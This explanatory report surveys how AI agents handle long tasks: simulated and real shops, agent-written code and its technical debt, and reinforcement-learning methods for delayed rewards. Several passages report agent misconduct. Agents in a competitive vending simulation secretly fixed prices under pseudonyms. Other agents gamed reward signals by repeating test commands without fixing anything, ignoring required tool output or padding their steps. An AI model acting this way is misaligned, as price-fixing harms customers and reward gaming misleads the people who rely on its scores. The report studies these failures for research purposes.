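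It is harder to tell forgetting from poor choice. In YC-Bench, about a third of clients offered attractive jobs that needed at least three times the stated work. The agent saw only its last 20 turns and its own notes, and in two thirds of runs the notes had no warning about these clients. Failure to identify them accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. But Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a job from a client on its blacklist even though the harness put its notes in the prompt at every turn.

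Agents in E-Commerce Bench also made poor use of prices they had already negotiated. Fan and colleagues examined repeat orders of the same item from the same honest supplier and measured how far each price exceeded the lowest one the agent had paid before. They compared this with the same prices in random order. A model that learned to bargain better should have overpaid less than in the random order, but 16 of the 18 models overpaid more. The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the latter from the same company as the test.

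The harness deleted old messages when the prompt filled up, and agents used their permanent notes in only 2.1% of tool calls. They may have forgotten the earlier prices or failed to use prices they could still see, but the data don't show which.

### Agents in real shops

Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, also gives agents real businesses to run. IntuitionLabs describes Project Vend, a collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic in which a Claude model ran a small office shop.

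The agents that Andon Labs was running in the summer of 2025 handled small tasks well but had trouble planning ahead. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents often put pleasing customers before profit. Several newer models have come out since, so newer agents may do better.

Pleasing customers can be an investment if they come back and pay full price later, but one of the report's examples was a bad deal. An agent enthusiastically offered credits at its happy-hour price, which Andon Labs describes as effectively a loan on terrible terms. If a customer pays 80 dollars today for credits worth 100 dollars of goods next month, and would have bought those goods anyway, the shop has in effect borrowed 80 dollars and repaid 100, which is 25% interest for one month. This is closer to short-sighted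 choice than most of the simulated failures, because the agent gets the cash and a happy customer immediately and bears the cost later. The agent may also simply have failed to do the arithmetic.

A later case is harder to judge. Distill Intelligence, which collects company news, reports that Mona, another Andon Labs agent, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and ran one event at a loss to gain exposure. The loss may have been a good investment, or exposure may have been an excuse for a bad event. To tell, we would need to know how many customers came because of the event and how much they spent afterwards. The sales figure also leaves out costs, so it does not show whether Mona's business was profitable.

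When Andon Labs staff stepped in at the real shops, they may have prevented losses that a simulated business would have suffered in full. The agents running those shops therefore probably got better results than they would have without help.

### What a final balance hides

A high balance can be partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench ended with 11.3 million dollars, but its other two went bankrupt at around day 190. Counting those as zero, it averaged 3.8 million. A model that went bankrupt two times in three would still have at least one surviving run in 70% of sets of three, since

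$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70.$$

An owner with only one company would care much more about the two bankruptcies than a ranking by best run does.

The harness also affects the balance. Chen and colleagues used a minimal harness for their main results. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for programming work caused this.

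CEO-Bench counts only the cash held on the last day, day 500, so the balance also leaves out the future value of the business, including any loyal customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 in its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. Winding a company down can be the right choice under this scoring, but a real owner would usually want the business to continue. To reflect that, the test would have to add the value of the remaining business to the cash.

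Agents in E-Commerce Bench sometimes stopped shipping orders in the last two weeks of the test. This did not help their score, which includes money from shipped orders that the agent can't yet withdraw, so they lost sales they had already made.

A simulator can also reward behaviour that would fail with real people. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen and colleagues warn that such suppliers may reward unrealistic promises from the agent. An agent could then look like a good investor because it talks well. In E-Commerce Bench, a language model only writes the suppliers' messages. A program with fixed rules sets their prices and determines whether they accept an offer, so the agent cannot talk a supplier below its lowest price.

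Some profitable conduct would be illegal in a real business. When the three models in the competitive version of Vending-Bench could email each other under pseudonyms, they began to coordinate prices. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Distill Intelligence, Claude Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, though it performed poorly overall.

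Looking further ahead could make this worse. Suppose each machine earns 10 dollars a day while everyone keeps to the agreed price. An agent that undercuts the others earns 16 dollars on the first day, but only 7 a day once they respond. After three days it has earned 30 dollars, the same as if it had kept to the agreement, and from the fourth day it is behind. An agent that cared only about its year-end balance would therefore keep to the cartel, while a short-sighted one would undercut it, lowering the price for customers.

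## Does faster coding by agents cost more later?

In a simulated shop, hundreds of decisions affect the final balance, so the later effects of any one decision are hard to trace. Software is easier to study because each change builds on existing code and most projects keep a record of every change. A change can also pass all the current tests and still make later changes harder.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches source code. Its first version has to handle only Python files. An agent can write rules for Python throughout the program, or it can first build a general part for reading any language. Both designs pass the first tests. But later requests add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java, and an agent that wrote Python rules throughout must rewrite much of the program each time.

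Programmers call the extra work that such shortcuts create **technical debt**. The shortcut saves time now but adds work whenever someone changes the code, much as a loan adds interest.

The most direct way to measure this debt is to record how long the next change takes. Comparable changes are rare, so researchers mostly rely on signs that appear sooner.

| Measure | What researchers count | Main weakness |
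|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Branches and loops that a reader has to follow | Some problems need complicated code |
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code | Some repetition is harmless |
| Warnings | Possible faults that software finds by reading the code | Many are false alarms |
| Regressions | Tests that passed before a change and fail after it | Faults without a test don't count |
| Reverted changes | Changes that developers later undo | Someone has to notice the fault |
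| Cost of the next change | Time, tokens or money | Later changes may be harder anyway |

### Agents that extend their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. The agent writes a program from scratch in the first stage and extends it in each later one. Each request describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each new stage with its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

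Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). They give each function a weight,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20 and five functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4. The large one has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

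That is close to the agents' average. Across 15 models, erosion averaged 0.68 and rose during 77% of runs, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and rose during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects shared on GitHub, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. Erosion grew about five times faster per stage in the agents' programs than per sampled change in the human projects. These rates are only roughly comparable, because a stage adds a whole feature, while a change in an established project may fix one line.

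Newer models did not consistently write cleaner code. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model in these results. But it rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest.

The agents also did worse as the programs grew. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. The share of stages at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per stage rose by a factor of 2.2. This fits the idea that poor code slows later work, but later requests may also be harder, and any program takes longer to read as it grows.

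### Does asking for cleaner code help?

Instructions to avoid wasteful patterns and needless complexity made the code much cleaner. Each cell in this table shows the number for a plain request to solve the problem on the left and for the same request with these instructions on the right.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with all tests passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
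| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

With the instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion was below the average for the human projects. But the code mostly still got worse from stage to stage, at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last. Asking the agent to write a plan first had a similar but weaker effect.

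Cleaner code led to neither more passed tests nor cheaper stages, although we would expect at least one of these if erosion and verbosity made later changes harder for an agent. Three to eight stages may be too few for the extra care to help, or the instructions may have distracted the agents from the tests. The figures for the plain request also come from each model's best run, which may favour that request. But these results don't show that untidy code made the agents' later work harder. The untidiness might matter more to people who have to read the code.

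### Agents that maintain other people's code

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) started agents on human-written code. In each of the 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a real project and try to match the behaviour of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes further on. They have up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. The published collection has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

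The score gives more weight to later rounds. With $a_i$ for the progress after round $i$, which is 1 when the code passes everything the later version passes, it is

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1.$$

Unlike a discount factor, this $\gamma$ gives later rounds more weight when it is above 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They tie at $\gamma = 1$, but at $\gamma = 2$ the second agent leads by 0.73 to 0.6.

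As $\gamma$ rose, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen moved up the ranking, and those from GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax moved down. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies train their models with different emphasis on maintenance. But a model that needs more rounds to reach the same result would also move up, so we can't tell from the ranking which models plan ahead.

Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided doing so in more than half. Within each company, newer models scored higher overall.

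Where agents succeeded, Chen and colleagues compared their code with the human version. Fifteen of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than people did, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a score based partly on complexity. The models also changed fewer lines, which the researchers take as a sign that people use extra lines to structure code well. However, the test told the agents to make only necessary changes, so they may have changed fewer lines more because of that instruction than because they neglected later maintenance.

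### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks compress months of development into a few hours. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 806 real GitHub projects that had started to use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study identified when each project started using Cursor from a settings file that users often store with their code, and matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

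The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over time. If adopters went from 100 warnings to 150 while similar projects went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of adoption would be 30 warnings. This assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor, as they did before adoption.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Clearly different from zero? |
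|---|---|---|
| Recorded changes (commits) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Duplication | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Most of the added debt came from having more code. Once the researchers adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

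Projects with more complexity and more warnings also added less code the following month, as one would expect from technical debt. But this explains only part of the slowdown. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gain from Cursor, far more than it did. Many developers may have stopped using Cursor, since the gain lasted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings.

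### A company that set out to double its output

The company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* had stronger reasons to keep using its tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

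By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as before the goal (44.3, up from 21.2). Only part of this increase came from AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two other methods put the average increase from adoption at only about 14% and 18%, with wide uncertainty. The gain grew the longer people used the tools, unlike in the Cursor projects.

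The usual signs of poor quality hardly changed. Over the period, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written work, developers were no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature.

But people were also reviewing less of the code. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Fewer reversals could therefore mean better code or fewer people noticing faults. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They did not measure complexity or maintainability, so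 their results don't contradict those from the Cursor projects.

The state of existing code may affect how much AI raises output. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer parts also use more modern languages, so age may not explain the difference.

### Why more code leads to few extra releases

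Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Using all three kinds of tool raised commits by 180%, but raised the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

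A release also needs work that the tools speed up less. Suppose it takes four days to write the code and six to review, test and publish it. Even if the writing took no time, a team could make at most 67% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks of this kind.

Technical debt could also hold releases back, but the study can't separate the two. Its only evidence about quality is indirect, from ratings and downloads in four app stores. More new apps appeared there, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

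### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Maintainers can reject a pull request that passes every test because the code is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. In an analysis cited by He, Miller and colleagues, maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. The later company study cites other work in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

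Acceptance of a pull request is weak evidence of its quality if nobody reviewed it closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A stricter test would measure how long another developer needs to extend the code. One controlled experiment cited in the company study had developers extend code that others had written with AI help, and found no loss of maintainability.

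### Can cheap rewriting pay off the debt?

If agents can also repair or rewrite code cheaply, technical debt may matter less than it used to. The best-known example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

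Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks, and Rust prevents many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun in Rust, but the rewrite took 11 days with agents.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, then translated all 1,448 files. Two other copies checked each piece of work for faults, seeing only the changes. Agents then fixed the compilation errors and kept working until the code passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Sumner watched for recurring problems and changed the instructions that caused them.

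Unlike most rewrites, the project had an old program that showed exactly what the new one should do, and tests that worked with either language. Sumner also deliberately kept the old design and left much of the cleanup until after the release. So the port shows that agents can quickly remove one kind of debt, the risks of manual memory management, but not that they can fix a bad design.

Cheap rewriting limits how much extra work a shortcut can cause. If technical debt would add 100 hours of work over a program's life and a rewrite takes 20, the owner can rewrite early and avoid most of the 100. But cheaper labour alone does not favour shortcuts. In the earlier choice between a patch and a rebuild, the break-even point stays at eight changes even if all work becomes ten times cheaper. Shortcuts become more attractive only if rewriting gets cheaper faster than ordinary changes do. A rewrite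 also can't undo harm outside the code, such as invoices already sent with charges missing.

It is too early to know how much work the port will take to maintain. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. On 19 July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his copy of Claude Code, but Bun's latest official release was still from before the port was finished.

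### How long the studies ran

| Study | Length | Later costs it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | 3 to 8 stages | Failed tests and more expensive stages |
| SWE-CI | Up to 20 rounds | Regressions and slower progress |
| Cursor projects | About six months after adoption | Complexity, warnings and slower output |
| Company with the doubling goal | Ten months after the goal | Reversals and quick repairs |
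| GitHub developers | 2022 to 2026 | Few, since it did not examine the code |
| Bun port | About a month in use | Obvious faults |

Only the Cursor study measured both the state of real code and the speed of later work, and it ended in August 2025, before the current generation of agents. The company study covers newer tools, but it spans only ten months, so it would not reveal a design that becomes a problem after two years. Some of that company's code dates from 2012.

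## How can an agent learn from results that arrive late?

The billing agent's invoices go out with charges missing because of one command, out of several hundred, that it ran two days earlier. To prevent a repeat, training has to make that command less likely without discouraging the useful work around it. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and related methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026. The agents in this research typically take 10 to more than 100 turns per run and often receive only one reward, at the end.

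### One result for every action

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each run's return with the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of run $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Every action in run $i$ gets the same advantage, $A_i$. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

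Suppose 2 of 8 runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every action in a successful run gets +1.73 and every action in a failed run gets −0.58. An agent that deleted the duplicate customers but repaired the damage in time to succeed gets +1.73 for the deletion. A useful check on Monday gets −0.58 if the run failed because of an unrelated mistake on Wednesday.

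These errors tend to cancel out over many runs, because a helpful action occurs more often in successful runs. But this can take a very large number of runs. Suppose the Monday check raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 290 runs with the check and 290 without. At eight hours per run, that is more than 4,600 hours, though the agent can also learn about other actions from the same runs.

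GRPO gives no training signal from a group in which every run fails, because every run's advantage is zero. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the run, 60% of ten-step runs succeed, and nearly every group of eight contains both successes and failures. Only 0.6% of 100-step runs succeed, so about 95% of groups contain no successes. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that the number of runs needed per update grows exponentially with the length of the task.

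Discounting does not solve the problem, because a discount factor distinguishes actions only by when they happened. If the agent deletes the duplicates at action 200 and the result arrives at action 500, then at γ = 0.99 the deletion gets 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%, of the weight of the last command. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 74%, but the harmless commands around the deletion then get almost the same weight.

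### Crediting changes in a forecast

Temporal-difference learning and return redistribution both rely on a forecast of the final result. With $V(s)$ for the return the forecast predicts from situation $s$, temporal-difference learning calculates an error after each action:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the error is positive, things turned out better than expected. Training then raises the earlier forecast and makes the action more likely.

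*RUDDER* (2018) introduced return redistribution. It trains a network with a memory of the run so far to predict the final return, then splits the predicted return among the actions by crediting each one with the change in the prediction that follows it.

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, both methods give the same credit whenever their forecasts agree. The table shows this for an invented, successful run of the billing move, where the forecast chance of success starts at 0.50.

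| Action | Forecast afterwards | Credit from the change | Credit from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old database | 0.60 | +0.10 | +1.73 |
| Delete the duplicate customers | 0.30 | −0.30 | +1.73 |
| Build the payment schedule | 0.30 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Compare invoices and find missing charges | 0.70 | +0.40 | +1.73 |
| Restore the customers from the copy | 0.95 | +0.25 | +1.73 |
| Switch billing over | 1.00 | +0.05 | +1.73 |

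The changes add up to 0.50, the difference between the result (1) and the starting forecast. The deletion gets a negative score even though the run succeeded.

All of this depends on how good the forecast is. If no earlier deletion of this kind had caused trouble, the forecast might stay at 0.90 until the agent found the missing charges, then fall to 0.70. The agent would then blame the drop on the useful comparison that revealed the missing charges instead of on the deletion.

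Temporal-difference learning corrects each forecast using the next one. This assumes that the agent's description of its situation includes everything relevant to what follows. In the simplest version, information about the result moves back only one action per run, so it takes about 300 runs to reach an action 300 steps from the end. Practical versions look several steps ahead.

RUDDER learns from the results of whole runs, which avoids the slow chain of corrections but requires the network to recognise the decisive event in a long record. On an artificial task, as the delay before the reward grew from 10 to 35, average learning time rose by about 9% for RUDDER and almost sixfold for Q-learning, a temporal-difference method.

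Training a forecaster for a large language model takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, according to *GraphHCA* (2026). Much recent work therefore tries to improve on GRPO without using a forecaster.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Starting several new runs from every state would show which action works best there, but at a prohibitive cost. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which gets a similar comparison from runs it already has:

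1. The model attempts a task several times, and GiGPO calculates the usual GRPO advantage for each run.
2. It finds states that occur more than once in these runs, and groups the actions taken from each.
3. Within each group, it compares the discounted returns that followed the actions.
4. It adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

With $G$ for the return after the action, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ for the mean and standard deviation of such returns from state $s$, and $\omega$ for a fixed weight, the total is

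$$A = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega\,\frac{G-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

GiGPO relies on states recurring and on states that look identical being identical. In a household simulation, an agent often comes back to the same closed cupboard. In the billing move, almost every action changes the database or the agent's notes, so exact matches would be rare after the first few steps. Two agents could also see the same "import complete" message even though only one had deleted the duplicates.

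Small groups also make comparisons between actions unreliable. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a state that eight runs reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and also succeeded. GiGPO's comparison gives B +0.38 and A −0.05 on average, although one success is little evidence about B. Such lopsided states rose from 9% to 28% of repeated states during training, because a model that mostly chooses one action tries the others only occasionally.

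The ECPO method pulls the average result of a rarely tried action towards the average for the state. It also reduces the credit from a state when results vary greatly even among runs that took the same action. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation in results, so B's extra credit falls below +0.03. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the second adjustment.

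With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, ECPO's success rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld's household tasks and 7.3 points higher in the WebShop simulation. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points.

### Judging an action in hindsight

An agent can also work backwards from the result. Suppose it compares invoices at a certain point in 10% of all runs, but in 30% of the runs that succeed. By Bayes' rule,

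$$\frac{P(\text{compare} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{compare})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{compare})}{P(\text{success})} = 3.$$

If 20% of all runs succeed but 60% of those with the comparison do, the agent can give the comparison some of the credit for a success. This is the idea behind hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts hindsight credit assignment to language models in a method called HCAPO. After a run, HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to the action it took. This assumes that the model can identify which actions fit the outcome, and the paper warns that small models may do so imprecisely.

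Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that HCAPO, in practice, compares each hindsight score with the average for the run and never divides by the action's original probability. An obvious action, such as opening the task file, can therefore score highly even though the outcome gives no information about it. RELACE measures the action's probability with and without the outcome and divides one by the other. It then weights the run's return by this ratio before comparing actions from the same state, as GiGPO does.

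On WebShop, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO succeeded on 73.8% of tasks. Weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and the full ratio gave 79.4%.

RELACE still has trouble with mistakes. If a failed run has a return of 0, every weighted return in it is also 0, so the hindsight scores cannot separate the harmful actions from the rest. In successful runs, RELACE ignores any negative result from the comparison to protect useful actions from noise, so the deletion in the table's example would keep its full +1.73.

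Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their ratios as measures of relevance, not of cause and effect. Zhang proves that a text record may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the old server is busy on half of all days, the log does not record this, and the agent waits on exactly those days. Every run succeeds. Perhaps waiting helped because starting on a busy day would have failed. Or perhaps starting would always have worked, and waiting on a quiet day would have missed the deadline. The log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to restore the same server state and try both actions. They could do this with a test copy of a database, but not after a customer has received an invoice.

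### What the newer methods gain

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes GRPO's advantage for the run with GiGPO's comparison for the state. The comparison gets more weight when a response was surprising, meaning the model gave it a low probability. It gets 75% of the weight for a response of average surprise in that run, and all of it when the surprise is at least twice the average. This assumes that surprising responses mark the points where the choice mattered. The assumption would not fit well for an agent that confidently deletes the duplicates, because that choice matters but is unsurprising.

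The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Where papers report different results for the same method, it gives the range. PPO is an older method that uses a learned forecast.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8–77.9% | 56.8–71.4% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| GiGPO | 86.7–93.3% | 67.4–73.8% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 81.0% |

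The size of GACA's gains depends on the baseline. On ALFWorld, GACA scores 10.2 points higher than GiGPO's original result but only 3.6 points higher than a later GiGPO result with updated software. GACA's score is also its best from a single training run, evaluated every five updates. After 150 of the 300 updates, GACA scored 92.2%, below GiGPO's later result.

GACA's own ablations are better evidence because they used the same training and selection procedure. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1% success. Shuffling the weights among the actions within each run lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which weight each action gets.

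*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries that an agent writes when its prompt fills up. The model cites the earlier turns that contained critical evidence, and the method compares similar cited turns across runs of the same task. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful runs cite it and no failed run does. It gets a larger penalty if only failed runs cite it, and no adjustment if both successful and failed runs do. This assumes that similar turns recur and that each contributes to the result independently. The second assumption would fail if a check was useful only because of an earlier backup.

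Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. Accuracy was 40.6% with Qwen3-8B and 47.0% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 32.1% and 41.4% for the next-best training method. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions, though each figure averages three training runs. Without the larger penalties for repeated failures, the 8B model searched excessively, did not learn to commit to an answer, and had an accuracy of only 26.5%.

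On GAIA, a set of web research questions for general assistants, training with Self-Credit raised the accuracy of Gemma4-E4B from 23.4% to 39.2%. GRPO raised it to 34.3%, while GiGPO, which does well on household tasks, lowered it to 13.3%.

The runs in these experiments are all short. ALFWorld allows 50 steps and WebShop 15, and agents trained with Self-Credit took just under 40 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. At the pace of the "Alex Turner" run, 50 steps would take about 11 minutes. Wang and colleagues note that RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, allows up to eight hours. At the same pace, an agent would take more than 2,000 actions in that time. None of the experiments shows that the methods work in runs that long.

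### Training on shorter horizons

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, which makes the effect of length difficult to measure. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning that differed only in the number of actions needed. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, because the agents rarely found successful sequences and the training method could not isolate the actions responsible for success. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an unofficial summary.

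Letting the agent choose larger actions that bundle several steps and dividing the goal into subgoals stabilised training and improved results on Sudoku, web navigation and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Bundling every five commands into one action would turn 300 steps into 60. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final reward would then count for 55% of its value at the first step instead of 5%. However, the agent can't react to an error in the middle of a bundle.

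Agents trained on the shorter versions often managed longer ones without further training, though this may not hold for every kind of training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned from worked examples of four-step tasks. It then completed all the four-step tasks, but only 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks. The longer tasks also required keeping track of more material, so length may not be the only cause of the drop in success.

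Developers can also start training with short runs and lengthen them over time. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents with a fixed limit of 20 steps learned at first to go back or try random links, because these actions appeared in successful runs. But on complex sites that required exploration, they eventually did better than agents with shorter limits. The paper's method raises the limit gradually. *KLong* (2026) applies a similar idea to very long tasks by extending the time limit in stages.

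### Rewards for steps and milestones

A developer can avoid waiting for the final result by rewarding steps along the way. The reward might come from a program that counts passing tests, or from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct or useful. This gives feedback on every action, but it assumes that high-scoring steps help the agent reach a good final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to produce steps that merely look plausible.

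Agents can exploit such rewards in simple ways. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for repeatedly fixing a problem and retesting, with a language model as the judge. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy was a set of programmed checks that can only lower the reward, subtracting a point for such repetition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a required tool and then ignore its output.

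The way a developer combines step scores also affects what the agent learns. If the scores are added, ten mediocre steps at 0.6 earn 6.0 and four good ones at 0.9 earn 3.6, so the agent gains by padding its work. If only the lowest score counts, the four good steps score higher, 0.9 to 0.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work in which switching from the sum to the lowest score substantially reduced the gaming of process reward models.

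Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that certain step rewards never change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, that measures how promising each state looks, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$r'_{t+1} = r_{t+1} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a whole run, the terms in the middle cancel:

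$$G'_0 = G_0 + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero whenever a run ends, every run from the same starting state loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies does not change. The potential must depend only on the state, and $\gamma$ must match the one in the original return.

An agent that earns a point each time a failing test passes can collect points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If the potential is the number of passing tests and γ = 1, the agent loses a point for breaking a test and gains it back for repairing it. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes the remaining points, so the total rewards of finished runs differ only by their final rewards.

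But the same cancellation makes shaping useless for some training methods. With γ = 1, shaping adds the same constant to every run of a task, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the advantages do not change. GiGPO's comparison of actions from the same state does not change either. Shaping helps methods that learn from forecasts or count only the next few rewards. The guarantee also means that shaping does not correct any fault in the final reward. *RLVP* (2026) says the benefit of intermediate rewards depends partly on whether the agent can reach the results they reward, and cites work in which simple rewards for each turn lowered performance.

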